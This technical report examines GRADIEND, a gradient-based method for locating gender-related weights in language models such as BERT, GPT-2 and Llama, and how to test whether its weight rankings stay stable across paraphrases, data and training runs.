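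In each training step, they pick a gender at random, take a batch of 32 sentences with names of that gender, and compute the gradients for both targets. They then update GRADIEND with the Adam optimiser, keeping the language model's weights fixed. Training runs for 23,653 steps and takes between 3.5 hours for DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and 24 hours for the instruction-tuned Llama.

The software library PyTorch normally chooses random starting values from a range that depends on the number of inputs. Because the decoder has only one input, its starting values would range from −1 to 1, far larger than typical gradients. Drechsel and Herbold instead use a range of $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about ±0.0001 for BERT-base, and report that this improved training.

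### From the decoder to a ranking

In their work on German, Drechsel and colleagues rank the model's weights by the absolute value of their entries in the decoder, $W_d$, and keep the top 1,000. For a model the size of BERT-base, that is about one weight in 110,000.

The learned update is dense, so it changes practically every weight in the model. To apply it, Drechsel and Herbold choose a value of $h$ and a step size $\alpha$, then add $\alpha(h\,W_d + b_d)$ to the weights. Even if the full update changes which pronouns the model uses, the top 1,000 entries alone might not, since the other 110 million small changes might add up to more.

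The documentation page aieng-lab's *GradiendModel*, from the research group that maintains the software, also lists importance scores based on the encoder and on the decoder's bias $b_d$. The choice between $W_d$ and $b_d$ matters more than it might seem. Suppose that training succeeds and $h$ is exactly +1 for female names and −1 for male names. Let $\bar{d}_F$ be the average gradient difference over sentences with female names and $\bar{d}_M$ the average over sentences with male names. With equal numbers of each, the squared error is smallest when the decoder's two possible outputs match the two averages:

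$$W_d + b_d = \bar{d}_F, \qquad -W_d + b_d = \bar{d}_M$$

Solving for the two lists gives

$$W_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{d}_F - \bar{d}_M), \qquad b_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{d}_F + \bar{d}_M)$$

$\bar{d}_M$ is "he" minus "she", so subtracting it is the same as adding "she" minus "he". $W_d$ is therefore the average she-minus-he gradient over all the sentences, whatever the name. $b_d$ contains the part that depends on the name.

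Two weights from a toy model like the one in the previous section illustrate the difference.

| | Input after "Alice" | Input after "Bob" | Entry in $W_d$ | Entry in $b_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with the same effect for every name | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Weight whose effect depends on the name | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Ranking by $W_d$ puts the first weight at the top and the second at the bottom, even though only the second connects a name to its pronoun. Most weights in a real transformer will have some of both effects, but those that push all sentences towards one pronoun should still rank higher.

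One rewriting experiment fits this account. Drechsel and Herbold searched for the update that best balanced male and female predictions in BERT-base and found $h = 0$, which applies only $b_d$.

The formula also means that GRADIEND's ranking should resemble one made without training a network, by averaging the she-minus-he gradients and sorting the weights by the absolute value of their average gradient. Comparing the two rankings would show what the training adds. Both methods' scores still depend on the scale of the inputs, as gradient magnitude does.

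The trained decoder may also fall short of the ideal solution. Adam usually changes each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. The learning rate is 0.00001 for most of the models, so 23,653 steps can move a decoder entry by about 0.24. If the average gradient difference for some model weights is larger than that, their decoder entries will still be moving when training ends. The ranking of these entries would then depend more on how consistently their gradients pointed one way than on how large those gradients were.

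### The names and the sentences

Drechsel and Herbold built the list of 1,398 names from 133,910 entries in government records from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. They kept names with a count of at least 20,000, which left 1,697. They then dropped 67 that appeared for both genders and, after checking by hand, 232 with another meaning, such as April, Florence and Drew.

A name described as "exclusive to one gender" may still be used for both, because the check for both genders covered only entries that had passed the threshold. For example, a name given to 100,000 girls and 15,000 boys would still count as exclusively female.

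The sentences come from BookCorpus, a large collection of fiction. Drechsel and Herbold preferred it to Wikipedia because an encyclopedia often describes famous people, whose pronouns a model may know from their surname or career. They turned each suitable sentence into a template with one slot for the name and one for the pronoun, and called the dataset GENTER. The table lists the main filters. The last column gives this report's assessment, not the paper's, of what each filter might bias.

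| Filter | What it rules out | What it may bias |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one name, from the list of 1,398 | Names that don't settle the pronoun | Rare, unisex and many non-English names are missing |
| No other name from a longer list of 40,351 entries | Pronouns that might refer to someone else | Scenes with several named people are missing |
| Every pronoun comes after the name | Gaps that a left-to-right model reaches before the name | Gender cues always come from earlier in the sentence |
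| The opposite pronoun and words like "his", "her" and "himself" are absent | Other pronouns that give away the answer | The result may apply only to "he" and "she" as subjects |
| None of 2,421 gendered nouns, such as "actress" | Nouns that give away the answer | Weights that handle lexical gender may go undetected |
| At least 50 characters | Very short sentences | Probably little |
| BERT predicts the right pronoun for all 100 test names | Noisy or ambiguous sentences | Sentences that BERT finds easy are overrepresented |

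The first six filters left 83,772 sentences. For the last filter, Drechsel and Herbold filled each template with 50 female and 50 male names and kept it only if the correct pronoun was the top prediction of a version of BERT-base for every name. This removed about two thirds of the sentences, leaving 27,031.

This strict test probably improves the data a good deal, but it may also remove sentences in which a stereotype is strong enough to override the name. If BERT predicts "she" after "Bob" because the sentence is about looking after babies, the test discards the template. This makes GENTER cleaner for studying the link between names and pronouns but less representative for studying gender bias.

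The judge also favours sentences on which BERT is already confident, so the factual gradients given to the encoder are likely to be small, as they were for German articles.

Each training template appears with many different names, so effects specific to one name, such as "Alice" or "Emma", tend to average out. Drechsel and Herbold set aside 10% of the templates and 10% of the names from training for the final tests, and another 2.5% of the templates and 5% of the names for choosing between training runs.

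### How well the encoder separates the genders

Drechsel and Herbold trained GRADIEND on seven models: four masked models (BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and three left-to-right ones (GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B and its instruction-tuned version). On test sentences with a hidden pronoun, the correlation between the encoded value and the gender label (+1 for female, −1 for male) averaged 0.978.

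They then added gender-neutral examples, which should have an encoded value of 0. Some are GENTER sentences with a neutral word hidden instead of the pronoun, and the others have no gendered words. The average correlation fell to 0.875. BERT-large had the lowest correlation, at 0.660, followed by BERT-base at 0.713, while GPT-2 and the two Llama models stayed at about 0.98.

An earlier version of the paper covered four of the models in more detail. In the table, accuracy is the share of examples that the encoder sorts correctly into female, male and neutral, with each class counted equally. The other columns show the average absolute value of the encoder's output.

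| | Accuracy with three classes | Size at a hidden pronoun | Size at a neutral word in the same sentences | Size in neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 61.2% | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.369 |
| BERT-large | 57.8% | 0.725 | 0.399 | 0.340 |
| DistilBERT | 75.8% | 0.999 | 0.321 | 0.242 |
| RoBERTa | 90.9% | 1.000 | 0.130 | 0.132 |

All four encoders were always right when they had only the two genders to choose from. The errors come from neutral words, which often get values well away from zero in the BERT models. GRADIEND's gender training included no neutral examples, so the loss did not push neutral words' values towards zero.

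The judge could partly explain why BERT does worst. If BERT's factual gradients are tiny on the sentences that passed the filter, the encoder has to amplify them heavily to reach ±1, which would also amplify the larger gradients of neutral words. This is at most a partial explanation, because RoBERTa is presumably confident on the same sentences and does much better.

The perfect separation of "she" from "he" also doesn't show that the encoder captures how the model worked out that Alice is a woman. The encoder's input is a gradient computed with one of these words as the target, so it only has to detect which word was used. A simple check would be to give the encoder the gradient for "he" in the Alice sentence. If the encoded value is male, the encoder is responding to the target word and not to the name.

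### Shared embeddings

Drechsel and Herbold excluded the prediction head, the layers that turn the final vector into word scores, from GRADIEND because they wanted to change the language model itself and not just its last step. According to aieng-lab's documentation page *Training Arguments*, GRADIEND by default covers everything except the head.

But in many language models, the head and the main part of the model share weights. The embedding matrix at the input and the unembedding matrix at the output both have one row per word, and developers often save memory by using a single matrix for both. The standard versions of all seven models do this, which is called tying. Because the shared matrix also belongs to the main part of the model, leaving out the head doesn't automatically leave out the matrix.

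PyTorch lists a shared matrix only once. In the forum thread *Layer not present in model.parameters()*, a user who wanted to train only the output layer of T5, another language model, could not find that layer in the list of parameters.

The effect on the gradient difference is easy to work out. Let $z$ be the final vector at the gap and $u_v$ the row for word $v$, so that the word's score is $u_v \cdot z$, plus a constant in some models. The gradient of the loss for that row, through its role at the output, is

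$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_v} = (p_v - y_v)\,z$$

where $p_v$ is the word's probability and $y_v$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other word. For the Alice sentence, subtracting the gradient for "he" from the gradient for "she" gives

$$d_{\text{she}} = -z, \qquad d_{\text{he}} = +z$$

and zero for every other word in the vocabulary, because the probabilities cancel out. The input side adds little, because neither pronoun normally appears in the visible text.

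These entries are probably among the largest in the gradient difference. Earlier weights in the model can affect the choice only by changing $z$, and the size of that effect depends on the difference between the rows for "she" and "he". The two words occur in similar contexts, so their rows are similar and the difference is small. The gradients for the rows themselves are the entries of $z$, so the small difference between the rows doesn't shrink them.

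In BERT-base each row has 768 entries, so the rows for "she" and "he" have 1,536 in total. A list of the top 1,000 weights could therefore come entirely from these two rows. Such a list would only locate the two words in the model's vocabulary, which can be done without gradients, and any two lists based on the same pair of words would agree just because both draw on the same rows. The encoder could also get its near-perfect score from these rows alone.

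Drechsel and Herbold don't discuss tying when they describe the training, and the problem would disappear if their code removed the output side's contribution to the shared matrix. There is some evidence that the encoder uses more than these two rows, since in the BERT models it also partly separates "woman" from "man", which have their own rows. RoBERTa's encoder hardly does this. Drechsel and Herbold conclude that it has learned something specific to "she" and "he", as would be expected if it relied on the two rows.

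Two simple checks could settle the question for the ranking. The first is to count how many of the top 1,000 weights are in the rows for the two pronouns. If the rows dominate, these weights should come in pairs, with the same position in both rows, nearly equal sizes and opposite signs. The second is to train GRADIEND again without the embedding matrix, which the software allows, and see whether the encoder still works and which weights enter the top 1,000 instead.

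### Failed runs and the best of three

In some training runs, the encoder fails to separate the genders and gives both the same value, either +1 or −1. Drechsel and Herbold report that the first few steps determine whether a run fails this way. They noticed this mainly with RoBERTa and occasionally with other models, depending on the learning rate and the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run). One of their three runs for BERT-base reached a correlation of only 0.076 with neutral words included, compared with 0.713 and 0.706 for the other two.

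A failed run should also rank the weights differently. If $h$ is always 1, the decoder has only one possible output, $W_d + b_d$, and the best value for that output is the average of $\bar{d}_F$ and $\bar{d}_M$. In that average, the general preference for "she" or "he" cancels out and the part that depends on the name remains. Training updates $W_d$ and $b_d$ identically, so each ends up with about half of this remainder. The highest-ranked weights would then tend to be those that a successful run ranks low.

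To deal with failures, Drechsel and Herbold train three versions for each model and keep the one with the highest correlation on the validation data. This is a sensible way to get a working GRADIEND, but reporting only the best run limits what the results can show about stability, because readers can't see how often the procedure fails. The averages in a later comparison of many features have the same limitation, since Drechsel and Herbold (2026), *The GRADIEND Python Package*, averaged over three seeds for each feature but included only seeds that had converged.

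The selection also relies entirely on the encoder, although the ranking comes from the decoder. Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge that the decoder is harder to evaluate, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that its entries have converged. When successful runs do agree on the top weights, the training setup can explain it. With the same sentences and an encoder that outputs ±1, a single decoder minimizes the squared error, and any run that trains for long enough should approach it, even if gender were spread evenly across the whole model.

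## How two rankings of weights are compared

Agreement between two runs on the same sentences is weak evidence. A stronger test keeps the concept fixed, changes part of the procedure, such as the names or the corpus, and measures how similar the new ranking is to the old one. If the two lists share 60% of their top weights, for example, that figure can only be interpreted by comparing it with the overlap for an unrelated concept and the overlap from repeating the procedure on equivalent data.

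### What each variant tests

| Change | Example | Should the ranking stay the same? | What a different ranking would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another sample from the same corpus | A different half of GENTER | Yes | Too few sentences |
| Another random seed | GRADIEND with new starting values | Yes | Unfinished or unstable training |
| Paraphrase | "Alice described the plan as well as ___ could" | Yes | Dependence on wording |
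| Other names | Emma instead of Alice | Yes | Dependence on particular names |
| Another corpus | News instead of fiction | Mostly | Dependence on genre, or too few sentences |
| Other target words | "woman" and "man" instead of "she" and "he" | Only if the weights serve gender in general | Weights tied to particular words |
| Another grammatical setting | The same German article in another case | Depends on the hypothesis | Separate weights for each setting |
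| Unrelated feature | "is" and "are" | No | Nothing wrong |

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, draw a similar line in a neighbouring field. They studied automated explanations of features, which are patterns that a second network extracts from a language model's activations. One language model describes each feature, another scores the description, and researchers often go on to use the features with the highest scores. The top of this list shouldn't depend on which example texts the first model happens to see, which model writes the description, or how it words it. A new corpus is different, because a feature may respond only to computer code, for example, and its score should then change.

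Rankings are harder to compare when the target words change. If the top 1,000 weights come from the embedding rows for "she" and "he", a list for "woman" and "man" will share none of them, even if the rest of the model processes both pairs identically. Comparing rankings for different target words is only informative if researchers also compare them without the embedding matrix.

High overlap between two paraphrases would be reassuring, but high overlap between grammatical settings isn't necessarily good. Drechsel and colleagues treat the latter as evidence that a model has memorised German articles instead of learning the rules behind them.

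Researchers can also change the scoring rule, for example from gradient magnitude to gradient times weight. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) distinguishes sensitivity to choices like this from the variation caused by a limited sample of data. Using more sentences can reduce the sampling variation but not the sensitivity to these choices.

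### Comparing the top of the list

Suppose that two variants give six weights the scores below, where a positive score means that raising the weight favours "she".

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First variant | 10 | −4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second variant | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.4 |

Top-k overlap is the share of one top-k set that is also in the other. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets, it is

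$$o = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}$$

The top three weights by absolute value are weights 1, 2 and 3 for the first variant and weights 1, 2 and 4 for the second, so the overlap is 2/3.

The Jaccard index divides the number of shared weights by the number that appear in either set. Two sets of size $k$ that share $ok$ weights contain $2k - ok$ different weights altogether, which gives

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{o}{2 - o}$$

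The example has a Jaccard index of 0.5. An overlap of 60% corresponds to an index of only 0.43, so readers can easily misread a comparison between papers that use different measures.

Both measures ignore the sign of the scores. Weight 2 counts as shared, although raising it favours "he" in the first variant and "she" in the second. A simple remedy is to report the fraction of shared weights whose signs match, which would be about half if the signs were unrelated. For GRADIEND, this requires making female positive in both runs.

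A weight's rank within each set makes no difference either. A weight ranked first counts as much as one ranked 1,000th, and a weight that slips from 990th to 1,010th drops out of the set. Méloux and colleagues note the same limitation in their work on circuits, where a stable core could exist alongside a changing periphery.

The overlap also depends on $k$. Drechsel and colleagues plotted it for related German rankings at many values of $k$. It often stayed fairly high and steady for small sets, fell as less consistent weights entered, and rose again for very large sets, because two sets that each contain the whole model must be identical. They chose $k = 1{,}000$ partly because it usually lies before the drop. This choice favours high figures, although the related rankings also overlapped more than their control group at every $k$ up to 10,000.

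Rank-biased overlap avoids a sharp cutoff by averaging over all depths:

$$\text{RBO} = (1 - p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} o_d$$

Here $o_d$ is the overlap between the two top-$d$ sets. In the example it is 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, 1 and 1 for depths one to six. The constant $p$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weighting decreases with depth. At $p = 0.999$, the top 1,000 ranks contribute about 85% of the total weighting. The gradual decrease makes the measure less sensitive to changes in the ranking around rank 1,000. However, the measure still ignores signs, and the choice of $p$ is as arbitrary as the choice of $k$.

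### Comparing all the scores

Spearman's rank correlation compares the position of every weight in the two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between weight $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of weights. It is 0.83 for the six weights above, again using absolute values.

In a real model, millions of weights with scores near zero dominate this measure. If two rankings of $n$ = 109 million weights agree perfectly on the top $k$ = 1,000 but are unrelated below that, their correlation is about $3k/n$, or 0.00003. Conversely, if the top 1,000 weights swap places with the next 1,000 and nothing else changes, the top-1,000 overlap is zero, but the correlation differs from 1 only in the fourteenth decimal place.

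*PRSM* (2025) reports a large gap of this kind for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. When a language model rephrased the search queries, the top 1,000 images for the original and rephrased queries overlapped by about 73% on average, but the rank correlation over all the images stayed below 0.04.

Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves, including their signs, but a few large entries can determine the result. It is 0.67 for the six weights, and −0.29 without the first one. If two lists each contain a million scores of size 1 with unrelated signs, plus a score of 1,000 for the same weight, their cosine similarity is about 0.5, entirely because of that weight. The rows for "she" and "he" in a GRADIEND decoder would have the same effect if their entries are by far the largest.

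Keeping the signs when computing the cosine also matters. Two unrelated lists of millions of signed scores have a cosine very close to zero. If the scores follow a bell curve around zero, taking absolute values raises the cosine to about 0.64, which is easy to mistake for real similarity.

Sometimes researchers have several gradients for each variant, such as one per sentence, and summarise them by a few main directions instead of one list of scores. They can then measure subspace overlap, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use as part of a method called spectral circuit analysis:

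$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert U_s^\top U_t \rVert_F^2}{\min(r_s, r_t)}$$

The columns of $U_s$ and $U_t$ are the main directions for the two variants. Each column has length 1 and is at right angles to the others in its matrix. $r_s$ and $r_t$ are the numbers of directions, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if one set of directions lies within the span of the other, and 0 if every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other.

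With one direction each, the overlap is the square of the cosine similarity, so it also ignores signs. It treats all the main directions as equally important, even if one accounts for most of the gradient. Overlaps for different numbers of directions aren't directly comparable, so the method compares each one with the overlap between random sets of the same size. This test is easy to pass because random sets overlap so little. The value and output matrices of a head in GPT-2 small have 98,304 weights, and two random sets of ten directions in a space that large have an average overlap of about 0.0001.

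GRADIEND allows another kind of comparison, which Drechsel and Herbold call cross-encoding. They feed gradients for one feature into an encoder trained on another and record the encoded values. This can reveal, for example, that an encoder for English pronouns also responds to German articles. Such a response doesn't mean that the two features depend on the same weights, because the ranking comes from the decoder, which is separate from the encoder.

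### Why random sets are too easy to beat

If two sets of $k$ weights are random choices from a model with $n$ weights, the number they share is on average

$$\frac{k^2}{n}$$

For $k = 1{,}000$ and 109 million weights, the expected number of shared weights is about 0.009. More than 99% of pairs of random sets would share no weights, so even one shared weight would be unusual.

Nearly any real overlap is larger than would be expected by chance. In the work on German, even the control group, whose rankings involve different articles, had a top overlap of 27.4% in a BERT model of this size. That is 274 weights, or about 30,000 times the chance level.

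van der Ben and colleagues express agreement as a multiple of chance, which they call lift. For two random top-$k$ lists from $N$ features, the expected overlap is $k/N$. Substituting this into the formula for the Jaccard index gives their chance level:

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N - k}$$

Each experiment was meant to use about 250 features, which gives a top-ten list a chance level of 0.02. After the explanations were reworded, the lift for the best-scoring methods was about 43, close to the maximum of 49 for a pool of that size. However, the same language model wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have made the scores look more stable than they are.

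With different example texts from the same corpus, the lift was near or below 1 for three of the four scoring methods, so the top ten features were no more consistent than a random selection. Average scores can hide this. For instance, one method's average for the smaller of the two models ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora. With another method, the top-ten lists from the Pile and C4 overlapped less than expected by chance. Both corpora are general collections of text, so it is hard to attribute this to features that respond to only one kind of text.

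van der Ben and colleagues suggest a lift of at least 2 as a minimum. This is reasonable for a few hundred features but useless for weights. Two lists of 1,000 from a model with 109 million weights have a lift of about 109 if they share a single weight.

### More useful null comparisons

Random sets are a poor comparison because some parts of a model have larger gradients than others whatever the sentence is about.

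One improvement is to match the random sets by layer or, better, by matrix. If the two real lists contain $a_m$ and $b_m$ weights from matrix $m$, which has $n_m$ weights, random sets with the same composition share on average

$$\sum_m \frac{a_m b_m}{n_m}$$

If both lists come entirely from one matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, the overlap expected by chance is 1.7 weights. If both come entirely from the rows for "she" and "he" in BERT-base, which have 1,536 entries between them, it is 651. Two lists could overlap by 65% even if their entries were drawn at random from these rows. A comparison matched only by matrix would not account for this, because the two rows are a small part of an embedding matrix with millions of entries.

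Matching also can't account for weights that have large gradients because their inputs are large on almost every sentence. The best way to detect these is to rank the weights for an unrelated feature, such as the choice between "is" and "are", using the same model, corpus, number of sentences and training settings. If the two gender rankings share 60% of their top weights and each shares 55% with the ranking for "is" and "are", very little of the agreement is specific to gender.

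Several unrelated features make a better null comparison than one, since any single feature might turn out to be more closely related than expected. When Drechsel and Herbold compared 45 GRADIEND runs on a multilingual BERT, those for race and religion overlapped more than most other pairs from different families. Religion would therefore be a questionable null comparison for race. They included no null controls, so they treat the patterns as hypotheses.

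*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows how a null comparison can prevent overlap from being misread. The study identified the circuits that handle differently worded versions of the same coding task in models with different numbers of nonzero weights. These circuits overlapped more in models with fewer nonzero weights, as if the model had merged them into one. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, and for one of the two tasks the two increases were comparable. The extra overlap could therefore come from components that serve many purposes.

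### The ceiling

A null comparison provides the low end of the scale for overlap. The high end is below 100% because a ranking from a limited number of sentences contains noise. To estimate the high end, researchers can split the sentences into two random halves, rank the weights separately for each half, and measure how many top weights the two rankings share. If they share only 70%, an overlap of 65% between paraphrases is close to the estimated maximum.

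Wu and colleagues used a version of this. They drew four non-overlapping sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000, found a circuit for each, and reported the average and spread of the Jaccard index over the six pairs. The sets should not overlap because shared sentences would make the rankings look more stable. Each half contains fewer sentences than the full dataset, so the variants should be the same size as the halves.

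A simple way to combine the three figures is to calculate how far the variant lies between the null comparison and the ceiling:

$$\frac{o_{\text{variant}} - o_{\text{null}}}{o_{\text{ceiling}} - o_{\text{null}}}$$

If the overlap is 60% for the variant, 30% for the null comparison and 80% for the ceiling, the result is 0.6. The result becomes unreliable when the null comparison and the ceiling are close together, but then little in the ranking is specific to the feature anyway.

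All three figures have to come from the same model and task. Méloux and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 0.561 when they resampled the same data and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. These averages cover different tasks, because one of the three tasks had no paraphrases, so the variant may not be as far above the ceiling as it seems. The resampling was also a bootstrap, which draws sentences with replacement, so each sample repeats some sentences and leaves out about 37% of the original set.

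### The highest of several overlaps

With more than two variants, the highest overlap between pairs will exceed the average. Three variants give three pairs, four give six and five give ten. If the overlaps were independent and followed a bell curve with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the expected maximum would be 60% for one pair, about 68% for three, 73% for six and 75% for ten. These figures are approximate because the real pairs share variants and so are not independent.

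Drechsel and colleagues report only the highest overlap for each group in their summary of the German results. The groups contain between two and five variants, so some figures are the highest of ten overlaps and others come from a single pair. This makes the groups hard to compare. It doesn't explain why the control group scores lower, since its figure is the highest of six overlaps and most of the article groups have fewer pairs.

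### A sound protocol

1. **Make the predictions first.** Write down which variants should leave the ranking unchanged and which should change it. Choose the importance score and several values of $k$, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, before looking at any overlaps.

2. **Measure the ceiling.** Split the data into non-overlapping halves and rank the weights in each. Repeat this with several random splits. For GRADIEND, also train on the same half with different seeds, to separate noise in the training from noise in the data.

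3. **Change one thing at a time.** Keep the number of sentences and the training settings the same for every variant. If a new corpus also brings new names, use the new names in the old corpus as a separate test.

4. **Measure several unrelated features.** Use the same procedure throughout, and add random sets matched by matrix, with the rows for the target words as a separate category.

5. **Check where the shared weights are.** Report the share of common weights with the same sign and the number in each matrix. Then repeat the comparison without the embedding matrix.

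6. **Report every pair.** Give the average and the range, and include the runs that failed or say how many there were. For each variant, state the corpus, the number of sentences and how they were selected.

7. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. For two sets of equal size, that means an overlap of about 89%. There is no obvious reason why the same threshold should apply to weights, so the comparison with the ceiling and the unrelated features matters more.

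8. **Interpret the overlap in relation to both ends of the scale.** A variant that should leave the ranking unchanged passes if it comes close to the ceiling and clearly exceeds all the unrelated features.

The computation is manageable for small models. In the German experiments, one GRADIEND run took about an hour on a single high-end graphics processor for the smaller models, so 100 resamples would take about 100 hours. A run on the largest model took about three hours on three processors, so 100 resamples would take about 900 processor-hours.

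Pruning can reduce the computing resources needed. Drechsel and Herbold used the gradients of only eight examples to discard 90% of the weights before training, and still recovered nearly all of the original top 1,000. When they kept only 1% of the weights, they still recovered at least 90% of the top 1,000 in most settings, although they tested this with one feature and one seed. Pruning also raises the overlap expected by chance. If two runs choose their top 1,000 from the same 1% of a model with 109 million weights, random sets would share about 0.9 weights instead of 0.009. The unrelated features should therefore go through the same pruning.

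## Whether the result survives new wording, new data and new training runs

None of the studies discussed here ranked an English model's weights by their relevance to gender using two separate sets of paraphrases, then counted how many top weights the two rankings shared. Drechsel and Herbold repeated their training with different seeds and tested their encoders on new text, but they compared encoded values rather than which weights were located. Other researchers have compared attention heads, neurons or circuits, often for tasks unrelated to gender. Their results are only indirect evidence of whether a ranking of gender-related weights would survive new wording, and they differ on how much wording matters.

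### Three runs of GRADIEND

For each language model, Drechsel and Herbold gave the same inputs to the encoders from all three training runs and averaged the absolute differences between the encoded values. The largest possible difference is 2. The correlations in the table include neutral words.

| | Correlation, run 1 | Correlation, run 2 | Correlation, run 3 | Average difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
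| BERT-base | 0.713 | 0.076 | 0.706 | 0.373 |
| BERT-large | 0.621 | 0.622 | 0.660 | 0.117 |
| DistilBERT | 0.939 | 0.862 | 0.860 | 0.179 |
| RoBERTa | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.953 | 0.024 |
| GPT-2 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.004 |

GPT-2 and the two Llama models barely change from run to run. BERT-base varies the most, partly because its second run failed to separate the genders. Even its two successful runs differ by 0.212 on average, about 35 times as much as GPT-2's runs.

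In DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the encoded values that change between training runs are mostly those of neutral words. DistilBERT's second and third runs have almost the same correlation, but their encoded values differ by 0.256 on average, so two encoders can be equally accurate and still encode many inputs differently. The rule for choosing the best of three runs excludes neutral words. For both models, the encoder used in the main results appears to be from the run with the lowest correlation when neutral words are included.

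Even perfect agreement between two encoders' encoded values would be little evidence that they rely on the same weights of the language model. Suppose the gradient entries for two weights are both 1 whenever the target is "she" and −1 whenever it is "he". One encoder might learn to use only the first entry, with $W_e = (3, 0)$, and another only the second, with $W_e = (0, 3)$. Both produce 0.995 for "she" and −0.995 for "he". In a model with 100 million weights, many gradient entries will rise and fall together like this.

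The located weights could also be more stable than the encoders, because decoders trained on the same sentences tend towards the same solution. Drechsel and Herbold could check this without further training if they kept the 21 decoders from these runs. Sorting each decoder's entries and counting the shared weights would give three overlaps per model. All three runs used the same sentences and names, though, so a high overlap would show only that the training is stable.

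### Wikipedia text and other pairs of words

To test the encoders on new text, Drechsel and Herbold built WikiGender, a dataset of texts from English Wikipedia. It covers five pairs of target words (she/he, woman/man, girl/boy, mother/father and daughter/son), with 1,000 texts for each word. The texts average about 400 words, compared with about 17 in GENTER, and contain headings and line breaks. Unlike the texts in GENTER, they can also contain other words that reveal gender.

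For "she" and "he", the encoded values transferred well in all seven models. Because the new text was fairly different in genre and length, this transfer makes it unlikely that the encoders depend on something peculiar to short sentences from novels.

The other pairs transferred less well. In BERT-base, BERT-large and DistilBERT, the encoders still separated the words in "woman"/"man" and similar pairs, but more values fell near zero. Drechsel and Herbold suggest this is because few words fit a gap meant for a pronoun, whereas "girl" or "person" may fit where the text has "woman". RoBERTa's encoder responded almost only to "she" and "he".

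In GPT-2 and the Llama models, female words tended to get only slightly higher values than male words. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the values for both female and male words were also shifted towards the male end. Drechsel and Herbold expected weaker results here because these models use only the text before the gap. That limit can't fully explain the results, since it also applies to "she" and "he", which these models separate almost perfectly.

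The shared embedding matrix could be part of the reason. When the target is "woman" and neither pronoun fits the gap, the gradient is close to zero in the rows for "she" and "he". An encoder that relied on those two rows would therefore give "woman" and "man" nearly the same value. The results for GPT-2 and Llama roughly fit this pattern, but they don't rule out other explanations.

Drechsel and Herbold propose training on several pairs of words at once to find a more general gender feature. This might well produce a broader encoder, but it would not show whether "she" and "woman" depend on the same weights.

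The Wikipedia test also applies an existing encoder to new data, so it doesn't test the ranking of weights. An encoder trained on fiction can recognise the pronouns in an encyclopedia even if training on the encyclopedia would have picked out different weights. To find out whether a different corpus leads to the same weights, researchers would have to train a second GRADIEND on Wikipedia and compare its top 1,000 weights with the original ones.

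### Spectral circuit analysis

The measure of subspace overlap comes from spectral circuit analysis, a method that relies on paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradients from different wordings of a sentence share a few main directions that come from the task, and that the rest is noise from the wording. They use the shared directions to rank the units of GPT-2 small.

Zhang and colleagues count 168 units in the model: 144 attention heads and 24 MLP matrices. A head's unit includes its value and output matrices but not its query and key matrices. They leave out the embedding matrix so the rows for "she" and "he" can't dominate the result.

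One of their two gender tasks gives the model a prompt about someone with an occupation, such as "The photographer wished that", and has it choose "he" or "she" as the next word. The paraphrases keep the occupation and the last word, as in "Apparently, the photographer wished that" and "It was the photographer who wished that". A language model drafted the templates, and Zhang and colleagues checked them by hand and with scripts to ensure that the added words don't reveal a gender.

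The method starts with 100 prompts (instances) and five paraphrases of each. For every paraphrase, it computes the gradient of a loss that compares the two pronouns, much like the gradient difference. It then averages the five gradients for each instance:

$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} g_{i,j}$$

If each paraphrase adds independent noise, averaging reduces the noise to about 45% of its original size.

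The next step groups the units into 24 blocks. The 12 heads in a layer form one block, and the two MLP matrices in that layer form another. For each block, Zhang and colleagues put the 100 averaged gradients side by side in a matrix $G$ and apply singular value decomposition:

$$G = U\,\Sigma\,V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how strongly the gradients extend along each. If all 100 gradients pointed the same way, a single direction would describe them. The method keeps the smallest number of directions, $\rho$, that accounts for 95% of the sum of the squared singular values.

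Finally, each unit $u$ gets a score:

$$I(u) = \left\lVert \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \frac{\bar{g}_i}{\lVert \bar{g}_i \rVert} \right\rVert \times \frac{\lVert U_u \rVert_F^2}{d_u}$$

The first factor measures how consistent the gradients are within the unit's block, using only the weights in that block. It is 1 if all the gradients point in the same direction and about 0.1 for 100 gradients in unrelated directions. The second factor measures how much the unit contributes to the main directions, per weight. $U_u$ contains the rows of the $\rho$ kept directions that correspond to the unit's weights, and $d_u$ is the number of those weights.

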